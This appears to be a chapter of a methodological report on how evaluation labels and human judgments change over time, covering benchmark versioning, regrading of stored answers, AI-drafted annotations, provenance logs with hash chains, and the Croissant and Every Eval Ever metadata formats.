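| Correct under version 2 | 70 of 95 (73.7%) | 65 of 95 (68.4%) |

Model B led by two points under version 1 but trails by about five under version 2. Model A's original score of 70% is not enough to calculate its new score, which could be anywhere from 65.3% to 76.8% depending on which questions it answered correctly. A reader who saw 70% one year and 73.7% the next might also mistakenly think Model A had improved. Evaluators should therefore report the label version with each score. Scores from different versions are comparable only after someone regrades the stored answers under the same version.

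The version must also identify the set of items. The research group Epoch AI says on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it runs only the 484 of the 500 problems that it has validated on its own computers. A model that solves 400 of the 500 scores 80%. On the smaller set, it would score 82.6% if it had failed all 16 omitted problems and 79.3% if it had solved them all.

For software problems, the version also includes the tests and the program that reads their results. *UTBoost* (2025) describes faults in the program SWE-bench used, which sometimes read a line of description as the name of a test. Correcting the program changed the grading data for 271 of the 500 problems and exposed 79 wrong patches that had counted as correct.

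Some newer benchmarks have clear rules for such changes. The policy in *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting harmful add-ons to AI agents, is to record clearer explanations in the change log but issue a new release when a label is revised. Old results stay with the old release. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes a benchmark that publishes a digital fingerprint of its files so users can check that they have the same version. Its leaderboard records the exact model and date for each score. AI models flagged 363 doubtful labels for this benchmark, and people corrected 211 of them. A log of each correction would also show who made it and why.

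### Regrading stored answers

If a project only removes items, analysts can recalculate old scores from a record of which items each model passed, but if it changes an answer or a test, they need each model's output. The patches from the top SWE-bench Verified submissions are public, so Aggarwal and Hu could regrade them without running the models again.

They asked a language model to loosen the unfair requirements in the problems they had flagged. The revised tests still had to reject the unfixed code and accept the original developers' fix. In one problem, a web form had to show a maximum length of 255. The old test required the program to store 255 as a number, so it rejected patches that stored it as text, even though the resulting page was identical. After the change, 22 of 23 regraded patches for that problem passed.

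Across all the flagged problems, the revised tests accepted 61% of the 2,186 patches that had previously failed. Each of the top 30 submissions would gain 33 to 60 solved problems, and 28 would change rank. One of the two joint leaders would fall to third place, and the submission previously in third would become first. These gains are upper limits, because looser tests can also accept wrong patches. When Aggarwal and Hu made the language model loosen tests that seemed fair, 29% of failed patches passed, and many of the newly passing patches they inspected had missed a related case.

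If a model's answers weren't stored, researchers can rerun the model on the original and corrected versions of a test, as long as it is still available. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) describes this for a test of office tasks. GPT-4 scored 49% on the original version and 57% on the corrected one, so eight points of any apparent progress since 2024 could come from the corrections.

Corrections can also move scores in both directions. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines image benchmarks built from pictures that earlier models had misclassified, which therefore contain many wrong labels. When graders accepted corrected answers but still gave credit for the wrong original labels, the best model's score rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. On a set of images where the wrong labels no longer earned credit, its score rose by only one point, because the model also lost credit for some wrong answers.

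Regrading can introduce new errors. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) covers τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents that lets users regrade old conversations with new software. One announced update to the banking tasks reversed 4 of 136 comparisons between pairs of submissions and moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Regrading four older files of airline tasks changed 77 of 800 results, some to pass and others to fail. The software sometimes recreated a conversation without the tools that the simulated customer had used, then graded the result as if nothing were missing. The old grades and the version of the grading software are therefore worth keeping along with the new results.

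### New raters for an old search collection

Search researchers have been replacing human judgments for longer, to check whether the rankings of search systems change. They compare systems on fixed collections of queries and passages that people have graded for relevance. One popular collection comes from the 2019 Deep Learning track of TREC, a series of evaluations run by the US standards agency NIST.

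Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, assigned each of its 43 queries to two new raters from a pool of eight search researchers. The raters regraded every passage originally graded 1 or higher and a sample of those graded 0. They did not see the original grades.

Agreement was low. In comparisons that included the original raters, Cohen's kappa was 0.11 to 0.19 for the four grades and about 0.3 for a choice between relevant and not relevant. The queries came with no explanation of what the searcher wanted. For a query about types of speech disorder in cerebral palsy, one rater imagined a patient's sibling who wanted to know what to expect, while the other imagined a medical reader who needed specific types and so rejected almost every passage.

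Even so, the ranking of search systems changed little. Parry and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

The average tau was 0.879 with only the new grades and 0.897 with a mix of new and original grades. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.879 means that about 94% of pairs of systems kept their order. An earlier study of news articles found a similar figure, 0.890. Disagreement about individual passages probably affects a ranking less because a strict rater lowers every system's score, and one rater's unusual reading affects only a few queries.

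This does not conflict with the reshuffling that Aggarwal and Hu found. The top 30 programming submissions had solved between 353 and 396 problems, so regrading a few patches could change their order. The search collection, by contrast, covered 75 original systems of very different types and quality, as well as newer ones.

Many keyword-matching systems kept their ranks. Systems that use large language models, or learned from such models' output, were the least stable. Those that used GPT-4o to reorder keyword search results fell significantly, though they were steadier when they started from better results. RankZephyr, another language-model system, often rose. The new grades therefore support most of the old ranking but leave doubt about the order of the leading systems.

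Parry and colleagues also treated the new raters as search systems and scored their ordering of passages against the original grades. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards placing the best passages near the top, the raters' averaged grades scored 0.81, compared with 0.78 to 0.80 for the leading systems. A system that scored well above 0.81 would match the original raters better than other qualified people do, which may reflect those raters' particular reading of the queries more than better search. Parry and colleagues suspect that years of development on the same collection have already moved some systems toward that reading. But the new raters also tended to give lower grades, so the shifts in ranking could partly reflect a different standard.

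Scores also depend on the rule for converting grades into "relevant" or "not relevant." NIST's *TREC 2019* page counts a document with a grade of 1 as relevant but a passage with the same grade as not relevant, because the passage is on topic but doesn't answer the question. Applying the document rule to passages would produce different scores from the same judgments.

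## AI-drafted labels: recording each step to a final judgment

The raters who regraded the search collection did not see the original grades. Many projects now instead show raters a label that an AI model has drafted, which they can accept or change. Correcting a draft can be quicker than starting from nothing, but a final label of "harmful" then looks the same whether the rater reached it alone or left the model's answer in place.

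*Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2026) measured how AI drafts affected labeling on a deliberately ambiguous task. Eighteen university volunteers labeled events in 30 surveillance-style videos, marking where each event started and ended, naming it, and flagging it as normal or abnormal. Each volunteer labeled five videos from scratch and five others with an editable AI draft on the timeline. Every video received six sets of labels, on average three made from scratch and three made with a draft.

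| Measure | From scratch | With AI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per video | 190 seconds | 146 seconds |
| Agreement between pairs of raters (AMI) | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Match with the six-rater consensus (AMI) | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Spread of start times | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| Spread of end times | 2.10 | 1.21 |
| Variance in the number of events | 0.72 | 1.26 |
| Entropy of event names | 1.18 | 1.17 |
| Entropy of normal/abnormal flags | 0.64 | 0.60 |

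Adjusted mutual information (AMI) measures how similarly two people divided a video into parts. It is 0 when the divisions are as similar as chance would produce and 1 when they are identical.

The drafts saved raters about 23% of their time (95% confidence interval: 12% to 33%). Raters with drafts placed event boundaries more consistently but varied more in how many events they marked. Because entropy hardly changed, Gutiérrez and colleagues suggest that the drafts mainly helped with the timing of events and did not greatly reduce the variety of interpretations. They warn that the study is too small to rule out subtler effects.

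The entropy figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers pooled all the labels for a video before calculating them. If every rater calls the first half of a video normal and the second half abnormal, they agree completely, yet the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two labels. It would still be 1 bit if half of the raters swapped the two labels. AMI would not detect that disagreement either, because it ignores what raters call each part. Comparing the raters' labels for the same moments would show whether drafts made them agree more about meaning.

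The record of edits shows that raters did not simply approve every draft as it was. They left 24% of the drafted segments unchanged, moved a boundary in 65%, and changed the name or flag in 50%. But they deleted none of the segments, and they moved boundaries by an average of only 1.1 to 1.4 seconds. A rater who shifts an event by a second has still accepted the model's suggestion that something happened there. Such small shifts would also rarely affect AMI, which the researchers calculated from 25-second stretches of video, so the boundary changes probably explain little of the rise in agreement.

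### Agreement that comes from the draft

Two raters who see the same draft can agree more without judging any better. Suppose that any two independent judgments match with probability a, including a rater's and the model's. If each rater copies the draft for a random share c of the items and judges the rest alone, then:

agreement between raters = c² + (1 − c²) × a

match between rater and draft = c + (1 − c) × a

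With a = 60% and c = 50%, agreement between raters rises from 60% to 70%, and the model's apparent accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. The model has not improved, and each rater has made no judgment of their own on half the items.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a similar pattern in an experiment with 410 crowdworkers. In the main task, raters tagged 200 excerpts from community conversations about health and vaccination with themes such as "Family & Friends". Five people tagged each excerpt, and a tag counted if at least three chose it. Raters who did not see GPT-4's proposed tags chose 40% of them. Raters who saw them chose 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. Raters accepted most of the proposed tags even in the version that told them the tags came from AI.

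When the researchers used the unaided labels as the correct answers, GPT-4 had an average F1 score of 0.47. (F1 combines the share of a model's tags that are correct with the share of correct tags that it finds.) With the assisted labels, the same GPT-4 output scored 0.79. Conclusions about the community also changed. Unaided raters applied the theme "Basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts, while raters who saw text suggestions applied it to 19.

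The experiment does not show which labels were better, because GPT-4 may have noticed themes that the unaided raters overlooked. It does show that the assisted labels cannot serve as an independent test of GPT-4. Raters took 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt with GPT-4's suggestions and 54 without them, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. Only the video study found that assistance saved time, perhaps because drawing segments on a timeline is slow, whereas ticking a theme is quick.

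*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers from seven conferences between 2020 and 2025. It describes a shift from people producing labels to people checking a machine's labels, and cites six papers as evidence that workers more readily confirm a plausible suggestion than make the effort to disagree with it. The review grouped findings by theme and did not estimate the size of this effect, for which controlled experiments are better evidence. It also found that projects often fail to record workers' discretionary decisions, such as how to treat a borderline case, and keep old labels indefinitely without version numbers.

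### Comparing a rater with a consensus that includes them

In the video study, the consensus for each video combined all six raters, including the one being compared with it. Raters with and without drafts matched this consensus about equally well, but that may not mean the drafts had little influence, because counting a rater's own label in the consensus can raise their agreement with it. If six raters chose between two labels by flipping coins, each would match the majority of all six about 66% of the time, with ties settled by another coin flip, but would match the majority of the other five only 50% of the time.

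The consensus also included about three raters per video who had seen the draft, so it was not a neutral standard for either group. A better test would compare each rater only with others who had worked without a draft. Gutiérrez and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and do not treat the similar scores as proof that the drafts had no influence.

Agreement tends to be higher with a consensus than with individual raters, even when the consensus comes from other people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares labels from AI models with those of three human coders. Krippendorff's alpha was on average 0.08 higher against the coders' majority label than against individual coders' labels, probably because a majority vote cancels out some individual errors and quirks. A report that gives a model's agreement "with humans" should therefore state whether it means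 individuals or their majority.

### When an AI judge selects the items

An AI model can also influence an evaluation by deciding which items people see. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) had AI judges look for errors in each step of AI agents' work on customer-service and data-analysis tasks. Three experienced data scientists then reviewed the judges' 1,131 criticisms. They rated 555 as "spot on", 289 as right about where the error was but poorly reasoned, and 287 as criticisms the judge should not have made. By these ratings, the judges located a real error in 844 cases, or 75%.

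This figure is the judges' *precision*, which differs from their *recall*:

precision = real errors flagged / all steps flagged

recall = real errors flagged / all real errors

The raters reviewed only the flagged steps, because checking the others would have taken much longer. Their labels therefore cannot show how many errors the judges missed. Suppose a judge flags 100 steps and 75 contain real errors. Its recall is 75% if it missed 25 other errors and 25% if it missed 225, but the raters' labels would be the same in both cases.

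Comparing judges on the same tasks reveals some of the errors they missed, but not those that every judge missed. Of the 248 steps that the model Qwen3 flagged, 87% contained a real error, compared with 84% of the 430 steps that GPT-OSS-120B flagged at its high reasoning setting. Despite its slightly higher precision, Qwen3 must have missed at least 146 errors, because it found 216 and GPT-OSS-120B found 362.

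To estimate recall, raters could also check a random sample of unflagged steps. If there were 900 of these and raters found 5 errors in a sample of 90, the flagged set would be missing about 50 errors. The estimated recall would be 75 / (75 + 50) = 60%. With so few errors in the sample, though, the true recall could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%.

Selection can also create a false impression of drift. If a project switches to a judge that flags only blatant errors, raters will confirm a larger share of its flags even if their own standard has not changed. In *Counsel*, the raters read each of the judge's criticisms before giving a verdict, so their high agreement (an alpha of 0.78 on the 15 tasks that all three reviewed) could partly reflect shared reliance on those criticisms.

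### What to keep with an assisted judgment

These problems are much easier to detect if a project keeps the following facts.

| Fact | Later use |
|---|---|
| Full text of the AI draft | Measure how often raters kept it |
| Model version, prompt, settings and date | Separate a change of model from a change in the raters |
| What the rater saw, and when | Identify judgments that a draft could have influenced |
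| First answer without the draft, if any | Measure how far the draft moved the rater |
| Each edit and the reason for it | Distinguish a corrected label from an accepted one |
| How the project selected the item | Estimate what the selection left out |

A project needs to store the draft label itself because it may be unable to recreate that draft later. *LearnAdapt Praxis* (2026), which describes a workplace-learning system that logs AI assistance, notes that a model's name is not enough to reproduce an old response exactly. *Quantitative Evidence Mining for Plausibility-Aware Biomedical AI* (2026) recommends recording the version of a source document separately from the version of the model that processed it, because either can change without the other. A project should likewise record an item's version separately from the version of the model that drafts its label.

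Records can lack important facts even when a standard has fields for them. *VIDS* (2026), a standard for medical images, has fields for the annotator, the software and its version, the date, the time spent, a reviewer's verdict, and whether the work was manual, semi-automated or automated. Yet a record with only an annotator's code and the software's name passes validation. The threshold is deliberately low so that the standard is easy to use and readers can see what is missing.

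Asking every rater to answer independently before seeing the draft would lose much of the time that drafts save. Hiding the draft for a random tenth of the items takes less time. If raters' unaided labels stay the same over time while their assisted labels change, the drafts probably caused the change.

### One label's history in PROV

*PROV-DM* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, provides a general vocabulary for provenance records. An *entity* is a thing with a history, such as a chatbot's reply or a label. An *activity* takes place over time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* is a person, organization or piece of software with some responsibility for what happened. The table applies these terms to an invented example in which raters judge a chatbot's reply in 2026.

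| Entry | Activity | Agent | Entities used | New entity | Judged | Entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI draft | Model M, with prompt 4 | Reply, guidelines 2 | "Not harmful" | 3 March | 3 March |
| 2 | Human correction | Rater A | Reply, guidelines 2, entry 1 | "Harmful" | 5 March | 5 March |
| 3 | Second opinion | Rater B | Reply, guidelines 2 | "Not harmful" | 6 March | 10 March |
| 4 | Adjudication | Rater C | Reply, guidelines 2, entries 2 and 3 | Final label: "harmful" | 12 March | 12 March |
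| 5 | Later revision | Rater C | Reply, guidelines 3, entry 4 | Final label: "not harmful" | 2 June | 9 June |

Rater A saw the AI draft but Rater B did not, so only B's answer was independent of it. PROV also lets a log record the time of each use of an entity. Under PROV's definition of use, an entity cannot have affected an activity before the activity began to use it. If Rater A had answered first and then opened the draft, the log could record both an independent answer and a later, assisted one.

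In PROV, the guidelines are a *plan*, meaning a set of intended steps, and also an entity with its own history. Rater C's revision in June followed a new version of the guidelines, so it is weak evidence that C's own opinion had changed.

PROV distinguishes using an entity from deriving something from it. The standard gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. Similarly, the table shows that Rater A saw the draft, but it cannot show whether the draft influenced A's answer.

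PROV is so general that a project has to add its own requirements. For example, it makes times optional, so a record without dates can be valid. *LLMography* (2026), a proposal for documenting work with AI, points out that general provenance models do not specify how to record prompts, corrections or rejected suggestions. Formats such as Croissant and Every Eval Ever are meant for describing whole datasets and evaluation results, rather than the history of a single label.

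### Reconstructing the consensus on a past date

In an *append-only log*, people can add entries but never change or remove them. Rater C's revision is therefore a new entry, and the March ruling stays in the log. To reconstruct the consensus as of a past date, an analyst takes three steps:

1. Select the entries dated on or before that day.
2. Set aside any entry that a later one in the selection replaces.
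3. Combine the remaining judgments by the rule in force at the time, such as a majority vote or an adjudicator's ruling.

The result depends on which date the analyst uses. By 8 March, both raters had judged the reply and disagreed, but the log contained only Rater A's "harmful". By 5 June, Rater C had decided the reply was not harmful, but an evaluator who downloaded the labels that day would still have received "harmful".

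An analyst needs the entry dates to reproduce a published score, because they show which labels were available at the time, and the judgment dates to study when opinions changed. If a project enters all its March judgments in June, a chart based on entry dates will show a March change in opinion as happening in June.

PROV can represent both dates. A set of provenance statements, called a *bundle*, is itself an entity, so it can have its own author and date. A project can record that Rater B judged the reply on 6 March and that a colleague entered the judgment on 10 March.

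### Detecting later alterations with a hash chain

If staff can edit the file, an append-only log depends on their keeping to the rule. A *hash chain* can reveal whether they did. A hash function turns any text into a code of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and with a secure function nobody can feasibly find two texts that share one. In a chain, each hash depends on the current entry and the hash before it:

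hash n = H(hash n−1, entry n)

For example, a toy hash function could multiply the previous hash by 7, add a number that represents the entry's text, and keep the last two digits. The chain starts from 0. In the altered version, someone has changed the second entry from "harmful" to "not harmful", which changes its number from 45 to 46.

| Entry | Original number | Original hash | Altered number | Altered hash |
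|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 45 | 29 | 46 | 30 |
| 3 | 31 | 34 | 31 | 41 |
| 4 | 58 | 96 | 58 | 45 |
| 5 | 26 | 98 | 26 | 41 |

Every hash from the second onward is different. But the person who altered the entry could also replace the old hashes, and the log would again look consistent. An outsider can detect the change only with a trusted copy of a hash from before the alteration. If the project had published the original final hash, 98, in a paper or deposited it with an independent archive, anyone could recalculate the chain, get 41, and know that the log had changed. A trusted copy of the third hash, 34, would reveal changes only to the first three entries.

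A forger could easily defeat the toy function by changing the last entry's number from 26 to 83, which would bring the final hash back to 98. Real hash functions make this kind of forgery impractical. The widely used SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes.

*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes an append-only record of how people's contributions shape AI systems. It draws on software security, where public logs and cryptographic records help outsiders check that nobody has tampered with a program.

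A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when it was recorded. *LearnAdapt Praxis* similarly says of its own records that a stored description of a test shows that someone wrote it, but not that the software passed. A script can also generate records in the same format as a real person's, so an intact log could contain judgments from a rater who never existed.

The chain also cannot reveal a judgment that nobody entered. Staff could collect ten judgments and log only the seven they liked. Logging each assignment before the rater starts would expose the three missing answers, unless staff left out those assignments too. The recorded judgment dates could be false. A hash published on 12 March would prove that the first four entries existed by then, but not that Rater B judged the reply on 6 March.

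Hash chains also make it harder to delete a judgment at a rater's request, since removing an entry breaks the chain. One solution is to keep the judgment in a separate file with a long random number, and put only a hash of the two in the log. If the hash didn't include the random number, anyone could calculate the hashes of "harmful" and "not harmful" and see which one matched. Deleting the separate file's copy of the judgment and the random number removes the judgment but leaves the chain intact.

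### A pilot with genetics papers

Bouzinier and Etin (2026), in *A Semantic Model of Genetic Evidence*, tried a workflow that keeps several of these records, though they do not describe a hash chain. The workflow turns claims in genetics papers into structured entries. Each entry records a claim, such as a link between a gene variant and a disease, along with the method used and a credibility rating. A genetics researcher annotated four papers by hand. An AI assistant drafted entries for two more, and one of the study's authors reviewed them claim by claim.

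The workflow keeps the human annotations separate from the AI drafts. The drafts include flags for uncertain classifications and for assumptions with little support in the paper, and the pilot produced six of each. When the workflow converted the researcher's wording into a standard term, a note recorded the change. All 95 claims refer to a page and a short phrase in the source, because the validation rules reject any claim without that reference.

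The AI assistant drafted nine items for the two papers. The reviewer approved one as drafted and three with flags, edited five, and rejected none. Most edits changed a category or a credibility rating rather than the facts of a claim. Someone who saw only the approved versions would not know that the reviewer had changed more than half of the drafts.

Bouzinier and Etin present the pilot as a feasibility test. It covered six papers and had one annotator, so it did not test whether different people would make the same entries. The reviewer was an expert in data curation rather than genetics and checked only whether the drafts matched the papers and followed the format. The edits record what the reviewer changed, but nobody annotated from scratch the two papers for which AI drafted the annotations, so it is unknown what the reviewer would have written without the drafts. Measuring the drafts'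 influence on the reviewer would require other curators to annotate the same papers without seeing the AI's version.

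## Croissant and Every Eval Ever: records that software can read

The genetics workflow keeps its records in a structure built for one project. Anyone comparing hundreds of projects would have to learn how each one names its fields and where it stores its dates. Shared formats avoid this by using the same field names for every project, so a program can find the license, the date or the number of raters automatically. Two such formats are relevant to human judgments. Croissant describes a dataset, such as a file of answers and ratings, and Every Eval Ever describes a result, such as a model's score on a benchmark.

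### What each format describes

Croissant comes from MLCommons, a consortium that develops standards for machine learning. A Croissant file accompanies a dataset and usually contains none of the data. The *Croissant Format Specification* (MLCommons, 2026) requires the file to give the dataset's name, description, license, web address, creator, publication date and files. The current version, 1.1, also recommends the PROV vocabulary for recording where data came from. MLCommons (2026) calls the result "a detailed audit trail", but the level of detail depends on what the dataset's creators enter.

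MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024) defines a "responsible AI" extension that adds 20 fields on matters such as collection, labeling, raters and known biases. Nearly all of the fields take free text. None is on Croissant's list of required fields, but NeurIPS (2026) now requires responsible-AI metadata with every dataset submitted to its Evaluations and Datasets Track.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a format for recording evaluation results rather than datasets. In the paper's example, LLaMA 65B has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same knowledge test. The scores differ because the evaluations used different software, which a table of scores would not show. The format records who ran an evaluation, on which model, with which settings and metric, and where the result was published. A companion file can hold the model's output for each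 item. By May 2026 the project's public collection had more than 200,000 results. Nobody can edit a record once the project has accepted it, so contributors fix errors with an explicit correction or retraction.

These are the fields most relevant to human judgments:

| Format | Field | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Croissant | Publication date | Required |
| Croissant | Dataset version | Recommended |
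| Croissant | How raters labeled the data | Optional |
| Croissant | How raw judgments became final labels | Optional |
| Croissant | Number of labels per item | Optional |
| Croissant | Rater demographics | Optional |
| Croissant | Start and end of collection | Optional |
| Croissant | The rater behind each label | Optional |
| Every Eval Ever | Source of the result | Required |
| Every Eval Ever | Model, metric and score | Required |
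| Every Eval Ever | Date someone created the record | Required |
| Every Eval Ever | Date of the evaluation | Optional |
| Every Eval Ever | Results for each item | Optional |

The two dates in Every Eval Ever correspond to the entry and judgment dates in a label's history, but the evaluation date, which is needed to study change over time, is optional. Requiring it would exclude many of the results that contributors copy from leaderboards and papers, or encourage people to guess. *Review summary*, the EvalEval Coalition's July 2026 list of comments on the format, includes a comment that the date "isn't often available" for such results.

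Even when the evaluation date is filled in, it can mislead, because the same field can hold two kinds of date. Batzner and colleagues wrote a converter for logs from HELM, a widely used evaluation framework. The converter enters the date of the earliest request to the model, but if the log has no request dates, it enters the time of retrieval instead.

### One preference study in both formats

Suppose that in March, 60 raters compare answers from models A and B to 100 saved prompts and prefer model A's answer 62% of the time. The researchers then reword the guidelines, and in September the same raters judge the same answers again. This time they prefer model A's answer 55% of the time. The table shows where the details of this hypothetical study would go.

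| Fact | Croissant | Every Eval Ever |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and both answers | Columns in the dataset | Optional item file, one model per record |
| Each rater's choice | A label column | Item scores, with no dedicated field for the rater |
| Rater's code, age and gender | Optional details attached to each label | No dedicated field |
| Date of each judgment | A date column, if the researchers add one | One optional date per run or metric |
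| Guidelines version | Free text or an extra column | No dedicated field |
| First or repeat judgment | An extra column | No dedicated field |
| Raters' self-consistency | Free text | No dedicated field |
| Share who preferred model A | Optional statistic | Required score |

Croissant can identify individual raters. One example in the specification links each label to the code, gender and age of the person who gave it. The free-text field for demographics is much less useful. The extension's worked example, for DICES, gives 57 women and 47 men, and separately 27, 28 and 49 people in three age groups. Those totals don't show how many of the youngest raters were women, or which verdicts they gave, so nobody could use them to reweight the results.

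The guidelines version and the repeat judgments fit less well. Researchers can add a column for either, or describe the guidelines with PROV, but Croissant has no standard field for them. One team might call its column "guide_version" and another "instructions", and software that searched for the first would miss the second. The field for the number of labels per item would contain 120, the same value as if 120 people had judged each pair once, so a reader could not tell from it whether the study had measured self-consistency.

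The dataset's version number may not help either. MLCommons calls a dataset that keeps growing "live" and advises its owners to change the version number when they rewrite earlier data, but not when they only append new data. The September judgments could therefore join the March ones under the same version number. This is sensible for a log of votes, since otherwise every new vote would create a version, but an analyst can then recover the March data only if each judgment has a date.

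In Every Eval Ever, the study would become two records for model A, with scores of 62% and 55%. The required fields would not show that the guidelines had changed between them, so the model might seem to have got worse. The score also means little without the opponent's name, because 62% against a weak model is a poor result. The format works better when every model faces the same baseline, as in AlpacaEval, an automated comparison whose results Batzner and colleagues already convert to it.

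The format has a place to describe an AI judge, including its model and prompt, but no equivalent place for a panel of people. Researchers can describe the panel in an open field for additional details, but this brings back the problem of inconsistent names. Batzner and colleagues acknowledge that the format only partially supports human preference judgments, and they invite others to extend it.

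A smaller gap affects anchor items. Every Eval Ever can store a hash that identifies an item even if its number changes. When Batzner and colleagues reran one HELM test with the same recipe, the hashes showed that the old and new runs had used different examples. But the hash covers the prompt and the reference answer, not the model's output, so it would stay the same if someone replaced model A's saved answers between March and September. A preference study therefore needs a second hash for the answers that people judged.

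The simplest arrangement is to use both formats. A Croissant file would describe the table of individual judgments, and the Every Eval Ever records would give the March and September scores and point to that table.

### How much people fill in

A field is useful only if people fill it in, so Batzner and colleagues report how often the records in their collection contain selected facts. They calculated the rate for each of the 31 formats they had collected results from, then averaged the rates so that the largest source would not dominate. The model's name was always present and the web source nearly always (96%). The number of samples behind an uncertainty estimate was present 30% of the time, the platform that ran the model 27%, and the temperature, a setting for how random the model's answers are, 23%.

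The 27% describes a typical format, but a user who downloads the whole collection will find the platform missing or marked unknown in about 99% of rows, because one source, alphaXiv, supplied 71% of the results.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a website that combines Every Eval Ever records with descriptions of benchmarks and models. It has one view for researchers and one for policymakers. Readers can trace a headline score to its source, so "0.994 on MATH" turns out to be accuracy on one part of a 500-question version, as reported by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The site also flags missing settings, incomplete documentation, results that only the model's developer has reported, and scores that differ between sources. (A separate proposal with a similar name, EvalCards, is a reporting template without the linked data.)

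Across about 102,000 results, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic fact needed to repeat the evaluation. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation that Reuel and colleagues looked for. That figure depends partly on what their software could find, since a language model compiles the benchmark descriptions from public sources and may have missed details in appendices. Where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same model and benchmark, developers supplied the basic settings in none of the cases and outsiders in 16.6%. This result is harder to attribute to missed details.

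Only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party, so most published scores have no independent check. When several organizations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the site's 5% threshold about half the time.

The site maps names such as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" to stable identifiers to bring together results for the same model. The Arena study of harsher verdicts, however, depended on separating dated versions from names that could point to a newer model. An analyst studying change over time would therefore need the original names as well as the identifiers.

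The figures above do not show how often evaluation resources keep records of their raters, and a small survey could not settle the question. If one resource in ten kept such records, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 19% of the time. Finding none would therefore suggest that the practice is uncommon, but would not prove that no resource does it.

### Extracting the facts from papers

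Software might complete the fields when researchers don't. Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026), in *CroissantMiner*, tested whether language models can read a paper about a dataset and fill in 30 Croissant fields, ten general and twenty on responsible AI. For 102 of the 602 papers they collected, people checked every field of an AI draft, with at least three ratings per field, and the checked answers served as the answer key. The other 500 papers have AI-generated answers that nobody checked.

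The best of the 24 systems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reading the whole paper in one pass, scored 0.709 out of 1. With the same model, dividing the work into steps or among specialized agents lowered the score by 0.057 to 0.143, mainly because of omissions. The single pass left 2.4% of the responsible-AI fields that the paper documented empty, compared with 10.9% to 14.8% for the divided systems. Some of the divided systems had found the information but put it under another field.

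Newer models may well score higher, but no model can extract a fact that the paper omits. The answer key shows how often the 102 papers contained each fact about human judgments:

| Fact | Papers that documented it |
|---|---|
| How people or software labeled the data | 93% |
| Analysis of the labels' quality | 67% |
| Number of labels per item | 57% |
| Rater demographics | 43% |
| Labeling platform | 34% |
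| Collection period | 26% |

Most of these papers describe popular datasets, so the average dataset is probably documented less well. About three quarters of the papers omit the collection period, which is the fact most needed to follow a consensus over time.

Arda and colleagues used another language model, GLM-5, to score the longer answers on a three-point scale. To check its scores, two of the researchers independently scored 200 answers, including extra difficult ones, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two agreed on 72.0% of the answers. GLM-5 matched the settled human score on 71.5%, and its score was more lenient in 45 of the 57 mismatches.

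The two percentages are almost identical, but the model had to match a consensus, which is usually easier than matching an individual. Weighted kappa, which penalizes large differences more than small ones, is also higher for the human pair (0.739 against 0.663). GLM-5 is probably adequate for ranking systems, provided it is about equally lenient with all of them, but its leniency suggests the scores for long answers are somewhat too high.

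A larger weakness of the answer key, and a familiar one with AI-drafted labels, is that raters evidently accepted much of whichever draft they saw. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the original drafts. To measure the effect, Arda and colleagues had raters repeat the work for ten papers, starting from drafts by GPT-5.4. Against the new key, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.673 to 0.930, and Sonnet 4.5's fell from 0.824 to 0.634. The order of the other systems hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.903), so the comparison between them is fairly safe. But a score of 0.93 on such a test may reflect which model wrote the first draft more than how well a system reads papers.

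### Short forms and detailed forms

Both formats deliberately require few fields. Batzner and colleagues accept partial records because a stricter standard would have excluded most existing results, and Reuel and colleagues argue that compulsory forms have a poor history of adoption. Experience with the Human Evaluation Datasheet, which requires 104 answers for an evaluation of three criteria, supports them. Although Croissant's requirements are modest, Arda and colleagues cite a survey in which 16% of authors in the 2025 NeurIPS dataset track reported difficulties with their submission, mainly from hosting the data and generating the Croissant file.

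The argument for recording more detail is that omitted facts often can't be recovered later. A short record is enough to find a dataset or look up a score, but not to reweight the raters, measure how consistently each rater judges the same item, or distinguish a change in raters' opinions from a change in their guidelines.

The number of fields is a poor measure of a record's usefulness, though. Four columns in a table of individual judgments (item, rater code, date and guidelines version) would support most of those analyses. Labeling software can fill them in automatically, so they take almost no time. Writing careful prose for 20 responsible-AI fields takes far longer, and nobody can recalculate a consensus from it. A sensible minimum for human judgments would therefore require the four columns and leave most of the prose optional. Some prose is still needed for facts that software cannot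 log, such as how researchers recruited the raters and what they told them. Where privacy prevents publication of the table, the project could keep it under controlled access and publish only its hash.

### Completed fields that are wrong

*Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata et al., 2025) argues that describing a dataset does not show that it is good. A form can be complete even if it records that two untrained students labeled everything. The paper proposes DataRubrics, in which reviewers or language models score datasets against set criteria, so that weak quality control counts against a submission even if its authors disclose it.

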